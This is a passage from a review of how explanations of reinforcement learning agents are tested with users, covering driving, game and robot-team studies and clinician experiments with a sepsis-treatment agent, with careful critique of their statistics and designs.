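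*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system in which the language model runs its own experiments before answering a question. The model can add or remove a car, ask what a car was doing, or make a car act differently. When asked why one car had moved to the left lane, a language model removed a second car that was merging in front of the first, and found that the first car then stayed in its lane. The model can run up to ten such rounds, revising its explanation after each.

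The researchers tested this with five language models on ten traffic scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared the explanations with an expert's on a five-point scale and rated them 0.23 to 0.64 points higher than explanations written without simulations. This probably overstates the gain, because Gyevnár and colleagues used the best-rated explanation from all the rounds, while the models had only one attempt without simulations. A driver would not know which round's explanation to believe. With three of the five language models, Claude also became worse at predicting the car's next action. In one late round, a language model removed a car it had not tested before and based its whole explanation on that result. No people rated the explanations. The cars used search-based planners, so the experiment did not test a learned policy, though the method should work for one with a suitable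 simulator.

### One "why not" question, three faults

Kim and colleagues' tanks show how different faults would look to an operator. One of their questions was why the agent didn't hold pump 1 at 2.5 volts and pump 2 at 7.5 volts from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds. The answer was that the first tank would overshoot its target and the second would fall short. The faults in this table are invented:

| Fault | What the operator reads | What would expose it |
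|---|---|---|
| The system misreads the question and simulates 200 to 210 seconds | Both tanks stay near their targets | The parsed query, with voltages and times |
| The simulator drains the first tank too slowly | The first tank overshoots and the second falls short | Recorded levels from the real plant beside the simulator's prediction for the same voltages |
| The language model swaps the two tanks in its description | The second tank overshoots and the first falls short | The simulated levels and their targets beside the text |

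All three answers would sound equally confident. The misreading could come from a unit conversion error. The simulator runs in 20-second steps, so 4,000 seconds is step 200, and a language model that converted the time itself might send "200" to a tool that expects seconds. Kim and colleagues tell the coordinator not to divide times by the step length.

The slow-draining simulator is the hardest fault to find because the parsed query is correct and the text matches the chart. The operator could check both and still be misled. She needs evidence from outside the explanation, such as the plant's own records. Explanation programs can also contain bugs. Kim and colleagues corrected an error in their feature-scoring code that a user could not have noticed from the original answer. The correction slightly changed the results but not their conclusions.

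### Keeping the query visible

Fouilhé and colleagues' interface shows users its interpretation of their question before it shows the answer. However, the language model writes this restatement separately from the formal query, so the two may not match. It would be safer to have an ordinary program generate the restatement from the query the interface runs.

A menu or a drag between two swatches avoids this problem because the user's choice is the query, so a colleague who repeats it gets the same computation. With free text, the same question may produce a different query, and Kim and colleagues warn that the wording of answers can vary even with identical settings. Anyone reviewing a decision later would need the parsed query and the tool's output as well as the conversation. Terra and colleagues also cite He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju's *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) for the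 warning that textual explanations can make people rely too much on AI.

In safety-critical work, convenience alone does not seem to justify giving up a fixed query, since the planning study found no clear improvement in results. A language model could instead use the typed question to fill in a menu, which the operator corrects before anything runs, and a template could report the main numbers above any freer description. This would keep the fixed query and most of the convenience. It would work only if operators notice when the menu is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues showed participants restated questions but do not report how often participants caught a mistake.

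## Controlled experiments with users outside the task domain

In the planning experiment, people liked the language model's explanations more but did not make better plans with them. Experiments on reinforcement learning agents have the same problem, because researchers have tested explanations in different ways. Many ask people whether an explanation was clear, or whether it made them trust the agent. Some ask people to predict what the agent will do next. A few plant a fault in an agent and see whether people can find it. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others.

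Most participants have been students or online recruits, and most of the agents played games or drove simulated vehicles. These participants are much easier to recruit than physicians, and in a game the researchers know what the agent will do, so they can score participants' answers.

### Charts against text

Mishra and colleagues asked ten computer science graduate students to try both PolicyExplainer and a text interface based on Hayes and Shah's method. Some of the students knew machine learning, but all reported little or no experience of reinforcement learning. With each interface, a student read nine explanations of the taxi agent, three for each of the questions "why", "why not" and "when", and told the experimenter on reaching an understanding. The researchers varied which interface came first. Afterwards the students rated the explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly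 agree):

| Statement | Charts: median (range) | Text: median (range) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 7 (6–7) | 2 (1–5) | 0 |
| Helped increase trust in the agent | 7 (6–7) | 3 (1–6) | 2 |
| Easy to process mentally | 7 (6–7) | 2.5 (1–5) | 0 |

Pairing each of the ten ratings of the charts with each of the ten ratings of the text gives 100 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the text scored higher, with each tie counting as half. On the first and last statements, every rating of the charts was higher than every rating of the text, so U is 0. On trust, one student gave the text a 6, which tied with four ratings of the charts, so U is 2. All three differences had p-values below 0.005.

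U is the statistic for the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for two separate groups of people. The same students rated both interfaces, so a paired test would have been correct. The mistake is harmless here because all ten students must have rated the charts as easier to understand. If they had no real preference, all ten would lean the same way only about once in 500 experiments.

The times are harder to interpret because students gave up in many of the text trials, so the averages for the charts and the text are not directly comparable. With the charts, students took an average of 39.7 seconds for a "why" answer, 58.5 for "why not" and 56.2 for "when". With the text, they took 97.8, 86.9 and 55.8 seconds.

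More seriously, nobody checked whether the students understood correctly. Timing stopped when a student claimed to understand. A student who misread a chart in ten seconds but felt sure of it would have lowered PolicyExplainer's average time and probably raised its ratings. Asking each student where the taxi would go from a new square would have taken a few minutes and shown whether they understood.

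The comparison also changed several things at once. The text listed every condition for an action, while PolicyExplainer shows at most three rules, and students using it could also look at its other panels. Four of the ten students said they liked the charts because the charts were more succinct. The experiment never presented the same rules in both formats, so they might have liked a shorter text just as much.

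The taxi agent deserved the students' trust. Mishra and colleagues calculated its policy from a learned model of a very small grid, and it seems to drive optimally. The ratings therefore do not show whether the charts would have lowered the students' trust in a bad driver. The robot that carries only one box would have been a good test of this. All ten students explored it in a free session at the end and said that asking questions helped them understand it. But an experimenter was there to help anyone who got stuck, and the researchers do not report how many students worked out the one-box rule on their own.

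### Predicting the next action

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* reports an experiment that tested how well people could predict an agent's actions. Madumal, Miller and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three of the groups could pick "why" or "why not" questions about its actions and read the answers. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

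| What the group saw | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 8.53 |
| Clips, and which quantity the action would probably increase | 8.97 |
| Clips, and detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Clips, and shorter causal explanations | 10.90 |

The group with the shorter causal explanations did significantly better than the group with clips only (p = 0.006) and the group that read about single quantities (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either of those two groups.

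People rarely answered "I don't know", since the means hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues also scored the answers with no points for it. The mean of 8.53 therefore reflects actual predictions, even though answering "I don't know" every time would score 8. The scores correspond to roughly 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with the shorter causal explanations and 4.2 without any explanation, a modest gain of a little over one prediction.

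Half of the clips showed behaviour that followed a chain of causes from the training clips. The other half required people to combine chains they had seen separately, and people did only slightly worse on these clips. This is encouraging because a clinician who asks about one patient wants to learn something that will help with later patients.

It is less clear that asking questions helped. In the group that predicted best, the number of questions a person asked had no detectable relation to their score. No group received the same explanations without asking for them, so the benefit may have come entirely from what the answers contained.

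In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) tested answers to "when", "why not" and "what happens next" questions about teams of robots. Each robot acts on what it can see nearby, and there is no shared clock, so the records often do not show whether one robot finished its task before another. The researchers' answers keep this uncertainty. For example, an answer might be that robots 2 and 4 can do task C only after task A, and that task B *may* also have to come first. For comparison, they applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the results, which gave answers that did not express this uncertainty.

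Twenty-one people recruited through university mailing lists saw maps of a search-and-rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. For a "why not" question, participants saw a map on which the robots had failed to do a task, read the explanation, and then predicted what would happen on a second map. Each participant answered two questions of each type with each explanation method. They got significantly more right with the new explanations on all three question types.

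The effect sizes were between 2.2 and 3.0, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Differences this big on a short quiz probably mean that many questions depended on information that only one of the explanations contained. If task B may be necessary and the comparison method leaves that out, its readers can only guess the answer. So the experiment is good evidence that leaving out uncertain conditions misleads people, and it gives a reason to worry about the rules that PolicyExplainer drops. But all the participants read some kind of explanation, so the result does not show how much better they did than they would have with none.

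### Recognising what an agent is after

A person can also understand an agent's aims without being able to predict its next move. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three Pac-Man agents with different reward functions. One received the game's usual points, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, watched short videos of the agents. In one task, they described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. In the other, they saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for choosing the better player.

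The researchers showed some people randomly chosen moments from ordinary play and showed others important and varied moments picked by a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw a saliency map, a green heat map laid over the video to show which parts of the screen contributed most to the agent's choice.

| Moments in the video | Heat map | Better agent chosen | Score for naming the objects that mattered |
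|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important and varied | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important and varied | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who watched random moments without a heat map picked the better agent about half the time, as they would have by guessing, so they had learned almost nothing about which agent was better. Showing well-chosen moments instead significantly improved performance on both tasks, except that among people with heat maps, the improvement in picking the better agent (from 65 to 71 per cent) could easily be chance.

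The heat maps made no significant difference in any of nine tests. Huber and colleagues point to two results that came close: the rise from 54 to 65 per cent (p = 0.062), and an improvement in written descriptions of the strategies among people who saw the important moments (p = 0.088). With nine tests, though, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.1. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers.

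Some people in the pilot studies misread maps whose green areas were spread across the screen. They concluded that the agent was good because it was taking in more information, when it was actually looking everywhere because it had not yet learned what was important. The map was accurate but made a poorly trained agent look careful. Pilot participants who knew machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the second task of the main study, the 17 participants with advanced AI experience also seemed to benefit from the maps, but 17 people spread over four groups are too few to be sure.

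Reward bars, which show how much of each type of reward the agent expects, may be easier for newcomers to use. Huber and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Anderson and colleagues tested such bars, heat maps, and the two together. The bars significantly helped participants describe an agent's strategy, with or without heat maps. The effect of heat maps alone again narrowly missed significance (p = 0.086), and they gave no clear advantage when participants had to predict actions. The result for the bars is plausible because they show directly what the agent is trying to gain or avoid, which viewers have to guess from a heat map.

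### Searching for a planted fault

Users must be able to write a query before they can use ASQ-IT to find a fault. Amitai and colleagues tested this with 40 online recruits, excluding two who finished unusually fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions that asked them to match a clip to the query that would find it, a description to a query, or a query to a description. Guessing would get a quarter of the answers right. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent of participants answered correctly, and they did significantly better than guessing on all six.

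About nine in ten wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from overlooking the restriction on what happens during the clip. Both mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. A user who reverses the two positions, for example, still gets real clips of the agent, but they show a different situation from the one she meant. The experiment shows that lay users can learn to ask questions in ASQ-IT, but it did not test what they learn about the car from the answers.

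For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 13 graduate students to stand in for developers. Each had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, so they were not lay users. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in order of importance. The paper's first author sat with each student, who thought aloud throughout.

The researchers made a faulty driver by joining two policies. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen. From then on it tried to crash into other cars. The students watched two clips of this, suggested what might have triggered it, and then tested their ideas with the researchers' tool. The exact trigger earned three points, a partly correct answer one, and an unrelated answer none. Before using the tool, students could suggest several triggers, and a list that included the exact one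 earned two points. The final answer had to be a single trigger.

| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before using the tool | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger among the first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Clips watched while testing, on average | 30 | 47 |

The samples are too small to support the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for ASQ-IT. If the two tools were equally good, almost a third of such experiments would still favour ASQ-IT at least as strongly as this one did, with four out of eight against one out of five. The ASQ-IT group also started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.

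In the other group, four of the five students had the right trigger on their list at the start, but three of them dropped it for a vaguer answer. They couldn't call up more clips of the car in lane 2, or of it beside another car in lane 3, so they had no good way to test the idea. One student watched 108 clips, which must have included many repeats, and still ended with a partly correct answer. This student said that watching the same behaviour again would not help, because the task was to rule explanations out. Among the ASQ-IT users, five thought of the right trigger at some point and four kept it. These numbers are also small, but here the students' actions show why the groups differed.

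In a warm-up task with a different faulty car, all eight ASQ-IT users picked the correct trigger from a list of four by querying the options. The students with fixed clips mostly chose the option they had seen most often.

Both tasks suited ASQ-IT well because its menus contained the terms that made up the trigger. Some students suspected a cause related to speed, which the menus did not offer. If speed had been the trigger, they could not have tested it. The students also knew that there was a fault and roughly what it looked like. An operator normally knows neither, and has to suspect a fault before she starts searching.

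One student asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 1, to see whether the car would complete the manoeuvre or crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that ASQ-IT returns only clips in which the car completes it. A user working alone could have seen only successes and reasonably concluded that the car never fails.

### When ratings and test results disagree

Several of these experiments collected ratings as well as test results, which makes it possible to see how well the two agree:

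| Comparison | Test result | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter causal explanations against clips only | Better predictions | Higher for sufficient detail; no significant difference in felt understanding or trust |
| Important moments against random ones, without heat maps | Better choices between agents | No significant difference in satisfaction |
| "When", "why not" and "what" answers for robot teams against merged answers | Better predictions | Higher on all seven scales |

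In the first two rows, people did better without feeling that they understood more or being significantly more satisfied. Boggess and colleagues found much the same in a companion study, in which 20 people answered questions about diagrams that summarize a team's work. They answered 4.25 of the six questions correctly with the new diagrams, against 3.1 with the older kind. The researchers told participants their scores before asking for ratings, which one would expect to raise the ratings of the new diagrams, but only one of the seven ratings, for completeness, was significantly higher.

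The opposite happened with Gajcin's semifactuals and in the planning experiment, where people gave high ratings without doing significantly better.

Participants' ratings of an explanation can differ from how well they understood it, because a rating can reflect only what a person notices. A participant knows whether the text was tedious and whether she felt lost, but if she has misread a threshold, she feels as confident as someone who read it correctly. A short, tidy explanation often gets high marks because it leaves out the awkward cases, which may be the ones she needed to know about.

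Even careful satisfaction questionnaires may not measure understanding. Amitai and colleagues took their satisfaction questions from an established survey. They note that people gave very consistent answers to a similar set of questions in the COViz experiments, which used side-by-side clips of an agent's choice and an alternative. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9. That is good reason to think the questions all measure the same thing, but the answers could reflect enjoyment or relief that the task was easy rather than understanding.

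Ratings are still useful, because a very low one is a good reason to redesign a tool and a high one is a reason to go on and test whether people can predict the agent. The students who gave up on Mishra and colleagues' text interface could not have learned much from it, however complete it was, and a tool that people refuse to use in a laboratory will not be used for long in a hospital.

### Two experiments from outside reinforcement learning

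Two experiments on other kinds of program are relevant to the form an explanation should take, but their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a program that predicts them. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw a score for how much each feature mattered. A third saw a point counterfactual, which describes one altered house that would have led to a different prediction. A fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature. The difference between point and interval counterfactuals matters for reinforcement learning because PolicyExplainer's rules consist of ranges, while RACCER and GANterfactual-RL each present a single altered state.

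Only the group shown ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The researchers conclude that ranges are clearly superior, which goes too far. The improvement in the group shown point counterfactuals came fairly close to significance (p = 0.079), and the difference between ranges and points was not significant either. The experiment gives some support to explanations with ranges but does not show whether single points are any worse.

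In the next part, participants saw only a description of the house and had to guess both its price and what the program would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either guess. People had used the explanations to make better estimates while they could see them, but they hadn't learned to predict what the program would do. In the StarCraft experiment, by contrast, people predicted the agent's actions better after the explanations were gone. A choice among a few actions may be easier to predict than an exact price.

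*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses agents that follow goals and plans written by their designers (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). One example is an agent that fetches coffee and takes its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. An answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using that one.

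Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter, contrastive answers, and that these answers increased their trust, their feeling of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. He also compared explanations with no explanation, and was surprised to find no clear benefit from explaining. In some situations a full explanation did worse than none, probably because it is long and the reader has to work out which of its six parts matter to her question.

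This finding reveals a weakness in some of the earlier comparisons. Mishra and colleagues compared charts with a long text, and Boggess and colleagues compared their answers with longer merged ones. If a long explanation can be worse than none, a tool might easily beat it and still be no better than showing people the agent's behaviour without an explanation. A group without explanations takes little effort to add, and both Madumal and colleagues and Röber and colleagues included one.

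### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

A rise in trust is a good result only if the agent performs well, though researchers often report it as a success. Madumal and colleagues found that their explanations did not significantly raise trust, and suggested that their agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player. If so, the participants were right not to trust it more, and an explanation that persuaded them to do so would have been harmful.

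An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that a person working alone makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100. She follows an agent's advice in 60 cases, picked without regard to whether the advice is right, and decides the other 40 herself. Then she gets an explanation that makes her follow the advice in 80 cases:

| | Follows the agent in 60 cases | Follows it in 80 cases |
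|---|---|---|
| Agent is right in 90 cases out of 100 | 82 correct decisions | 86 correct decisions |
| Agent is right in 50 cases out of 100 | 58 correct decisions | 54 correct decisions |

The same increase in trust leads to four more correct decisions with the good agent and four fewer with the bad one. A questionnaire would show the same improvement in both rows.

She could do much better with the bad agent without trusting it any more overall. Suppose she still follows it in 60 cases, but these now include all 50 in which it is right. If she is right in 28 of the 40 cases she decides herself, she makes 78 correct decisions, 20 more than before. Neither an average trust rating nor a count of how often she followed the advice would show this improvement.

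Some experimenters now watch what people do instead of asking them about trust. Huber and colleagues paid participants to choose the better of two agents, so misplaced trust cost them money. But a clinician usually decides case by case whether to follow an agent's advice or her own judgement, rather than choosing between two agents. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study that comes closer to this, in which summaries of important moments helped people decide whether to trust an agent in particular situations.

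In the last part of their experiment, Röber and colleagues let participants choose between estimating a house's price themselves and having the program do it. The group with ranges chose the program significantly more often than the group without explanations. The extra trust probably improved their results, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. If the program had been worse than its users, the same explanations could have made the results worse. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, most people in every group relied on the program, and the explanations no longer made a significant difference. This reliance may not have been wise, since errors tended to be larger with those houses.

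To measure appropriate reliance, an experimenter has to mix correct and incorrect recommendations and count how often people follow each kind. The experiments by Mishra, Amitai, Madumal, Huber, Boggess and their colleagues on reinforcement learning agents did not do this. Such a test would be hard for a tool like PolicyExplainer, because its rules look just as neat when the agent has chosen badly. A lay user can catch the error only if the rule itself seems odd, and she needs to know something about the task to notice that.

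## Studies with clinicians choosing treatments

Clinicians usually have a treatment in mind before they see an agent's advice, so studies with them can show how people use an explanation when they already hold an opinion. Students watching a simulated taxi on a small grid have much less at stake and fewer grounds for disagreeing with the agent.

### Three HIV researchers and a guide

Mishra and colleagues worked for several weeks with three researchers who study HIV and vaccines, particularly in low-income countries. Each had at least four years of research experience, but none had technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. The collaboration included emails, video interviews and pair analytics sessions, in which someone who knows the tool operates it while the expert decides what to look at and thinks aloud. The three researchers saw both PolicyExplainer and the text interface, mostly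 with the HIV agent.

All three clinicians found PolicyExplainer easy to use and understand, especially compared with the text. One inferred from the clusters on the policy map that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs, with one state as an outlier. Two said asking questions helped them think through opposing views, and one of these singled out the "why not" question for making them check other possibilities.

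The clinicians also wanted changes. One suggested an agent that adapts to the physician's response and asked for more annotation for people who don't know computer science. Providing the requested confidence values instead of Q-values would require the tool to calculate something it does not calculate now, because two treatments can have the same Q-value even if one estimate comes from thousands of past cases and the other from six.

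Asking three experts is quite a good way to find faults in a design. If a chart confuses half of all such experts, there is a seven-in-eight chance that it will confuse at least one of the three. The sessions also show that people with medical knowledge can relate the charts to what they know. But the participating researchers mostly watched a guide operate the tool, so their sessions are weak evidence that it is "easy to use". Mishra and colleagues conclude that the explanations increased the experts' trust, but they did not include any bad recommendations to test whether that trust would fall when it should. The participants also had no treatment decisions to make.

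### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

The larger studies all concern sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal, but doctors still disagree about the right doses for a particular patient.

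The AI Clinician, introduced in 2018, is a reinforcement learning agent that recommends these doses. In their 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, its developers Komorowski, Celi and colleagues call it a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

The agent learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, without treating anyone. Its developers divided the records into four-hour blocks, and a program sorted the blocks into 750 groups by vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. Each group became one state. The 25 possible actions combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The program estimated from the records how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then calculated Q-values using survival after 90 days as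 the reward. The agent matches a new patient to the most similar group and recommends the pair of doses with the highest Q-value for that group.

These recommendations are hard to evaluate because the records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received. Researchers estimate the agent's performance by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched its advice, as Zhang and colleagues did for low blood pressure. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Of 100 patients, 60 have mild sepsis and receive no drugs, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 have severe sepsis and receive drugs, and 24 survive. An estimate for the policy "never give drugs" uses only the first 60 patients, so it predicts 95 per cent survival, compared with 81 per cent under the doctors. The policy looks better only because the estimate excludes the sickest patients.

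The critics had found that, in their own version of the agent, a no-drug policy often outscored the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the evaluation method keeps only the healthiest patients when scoring such a policy. They add that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor on average than doctors do, so its score can't come from the same distortion. This is a fair reason to think the distortion is smaller for their agent, but it doesn't show how large it is.

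They also simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' usual treatment. The simulation predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, close to the actual 22.5 per cent. This suggests that the model represents ordinary care well, but it is much weaker evidence about treatments that doctors seldom gave. In 237 of the 750 states, the agent recommends an action that doctors chose no more than 5 per cent of the time.

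When a doctor and the agent disagree, nobody can look up which is right. The doctor may be correcting a mistake or rejecting a better treatment. Agreement with the agent therefore measures at most its influence, not accuracy.

### A chart that explains the wrong step

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) retrained the agent on newer records from 18,143 patients and built an interface for it called the AI Clinician Explorer. One page lets users search for patients by age, outcome, severity of illness or treatment. They can find, for example, every moment when doctors gave fluids but the agent would have recommended vasopressors.

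The page for a single patient has line charts of vital signs and laboratory values, with abnormal values in red and arrows showing changes over the past four hours. One heat map shows the Q-values of the 25 treatments, and another shows how often doctors chose each treatment for patients in the same state. The page also gives the death rate for that state.

The two heat maps provide part of what the HIV researcher wanted from confidence values. The Explorer shows a Q-value only if doctors gave the treatment more than five times in that state, and the user can see whether a high value belongs to a common treatment or a rare one. The maps also showed that the agent often gave several treatments almost equal Q-values, which a doctor who saw only the top recommendation would not know.

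Another chart lists the features that did most to put the patient in her group, but it does not show why the agent gives that group vasopressors. The agent first assigns the patient to a group and then looks up the best treatment for that group. To make the chart, Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate program for each of the 750 groups to predict whether a patient belonged to it. They then applied SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

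Doctors noticed the gap, and one asked why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, would be a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart did not show why, and the doctor rejected the advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues considered explanation methods made for reinforcement learning but decided against them because such methods generally require training the agent differently or having an accurate model of how patients change. A surrogate decision tree like PolicyExplainer's requires neither. It would at least have connected the measurements to the treatment, though it would not have given the doctor a medical reason for the treatment.

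### Four patients, four displays

The researchers used a simplified version of the screen in a study with 24 intensive-care clinicians: 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors), three fellows (doctors still in training), and six advanced practice providers. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from the records. For both fluids and vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, stop or decrease it, or make no change.

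The clinicians saw the patients in random order, but everyone saw the four displays in the same order:

1. The patient's data, with no advice.
2. The data and the agent's recommendation in words.
3. The recommendation and the chart of features.
4. The recommendation and a bar chart of five treatments, ranked by the agent's score and coloured by how often doctors had used them.

Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately picked moments when the agent's advice differed from what doctors most often did for patients in that state. They also recorded what the majority of attending physicians in the study chose without advice:

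| Patient | Agent's recommendation | Attending majority without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76, low blood pressure, on a ventilator | Same fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |
| Woman, 39, diabetes and poor kidney function | More of both | More fluids, same vasopressor |
| Man, 74, heart failure, on a high dose of vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor | The same as the agent |
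| Woman, 63, low blood pressure | More fluids, same vasopressor | The same as the agent |

In half of the cases, the agent recommended what most of the senior doctors would have done anyway, once the researchers had simplified doses to "more", "less" and "same". A clinician who agreed with the agent in those cases was not necessarily following its advice.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful when it came with the chart of features than when it was given in words alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant for the bar chart of treatments. However, when the researchers asked the clinicians how confident they were in each decision, their answers did not differ significantly between any of the displays.

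Clinicians chose the same treatment as the agent in about 42 per cent of decisions (ten of 24) with each of the three displays that included its advice, and in 33 per cent (eight of 24) with the display that did not. Neither explanation increased agreement more than the plain recommendation did, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Advice may also have led people away from the usual treatment without leading them to choose the agent's. Full agreement with the attending majority was 63 per cent without advice and 50 per cent with it. With advice, 36 decisions departed from the majority, and only six of these matched the agent completely. This comparison is shaky because the 15 attending physicians were spread over four patients, so each "majority" comes from about four people, and their own choices count towards the 63 per cent.

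The fixed order of the displays is also a problem. Sivaraman and colleagues chose it to let clinicians get used to the screen gradually, but the chart of features therefore always came after the plain recommendation. Clinicians might have rated the second piece of advice more highly whatever came with it, because they had become familiar with the tool. Tiredness could partly explain why cases seemed 1.08 points harder with the last display than with the first. Four different orders, with six clinicians in each, would have separated the effect of the displays from that of practice, but clinicians who had already seen the fullest display couldn't have judged the plainest one afresh.

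### Taking part of the advice

The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud are more informative than the agreement rates. Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the agent in every decision. Three followed it completely when they were unsure and otherwise dismissed it. Two accepted at least part of its advice every time, and both were attending physicians, so some experienced clinicians also deferred to the agent.

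The remaining 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. The agent had no influence on 18 of their 36 decisions, and in six they changed their plan to fully match its advice. In most of the others, they followed some of the advice and changed or postponed the rest. One accepted a recommendation to start vasopressors, noticed that the patient had received no fluids, and decided to give a little fluid as well. Another agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would have tried fluids first and waited a couple of hours. A third was happy to let the agent set the exact amount of fluid once they agreed with the general plan. The negotiators rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.8 among everyone else.

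Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of these patterns to appropriate reliance, because the clinicians considered several reasonable treatments and used what they knew about the patient. That seems to describe good clinical thinking, but it does not fit well with how the agent calculates its advice. Each Q-value applies to a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. For example, the agent might give 70 to vasopressors alone, 66 to fluids alone and 40 to the two together. A doctor who would have given fluids, and adds the recommended vasopressor as a compromise, has then picked the worst of the three by the agent's own estimate. The doctor could see this on the heat map of all 25 treatments but not from a recommendation in words.

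Postponing part of the treatment raises a similar problem. A Q-value assumes that the doctor will keep following the agent's policy, so it no longer applies if she follows the advice once and then returns to her own practice, even though she may be right to do so.

Many of the clinicians' objections concerned the patient information available to the agent rather than the explanation. Eleven said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example by ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help, but the agent had no such measurements. Some found the doses odd. The researchers had set the dose levels by how common they were in the records, and the third of the five fluid levels was only 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Clinicians accepted four hours as an interval for reviewing a stable patient,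 but several would not commit to a risky treatment for that long.

Eight clinicians expected the agent to follow the guidelines, which generally recommend fluids before vasopressors. This is a problem for the agent's designers, because clinicians lose trust in the agent when it departs from the guidelines, yet it adds little if it never does. Explaining how the patient was grouped could not solve this problem. Several participants said their trust would depend on the evidence they had read beforehand, such as a trial in a respected journal.

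### Doses from 86 doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment that measured how much advice changes a prescription. The 86 participants were doctors with recent experience in intensive care, of whom 31 were senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior. Each doctor saw 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and entered exact doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

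For the other 12, each doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. In the baseline condition, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the peer condition, they also saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state. In the AI condition, they saw the AI Clinician's recommended doses, and in the last condition they saw those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses for that patient directly. They also varied the order, which removes the main weakness of the Explorer study.

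| Information added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid, ml per hour | p | Average shift in vasopressor, mcg per kg per minute | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made practically no difference. Nagendran and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, but three of the four AI results would still be significant after a simple correction for the six comparisons in the table, so the main finding holds. Their suggestion that AI advice influenced doctors more than peers' doses did has weaker support. The two kinds of advice recommended different doses, and finding one effect significant and the other not does not show that the effects differ.

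The table also shows only the size of the dose changes, not their direction, so an increase and a decrease of 50 ml both count as 50. A large shift is not necessarily an improvement, for the same reason that agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

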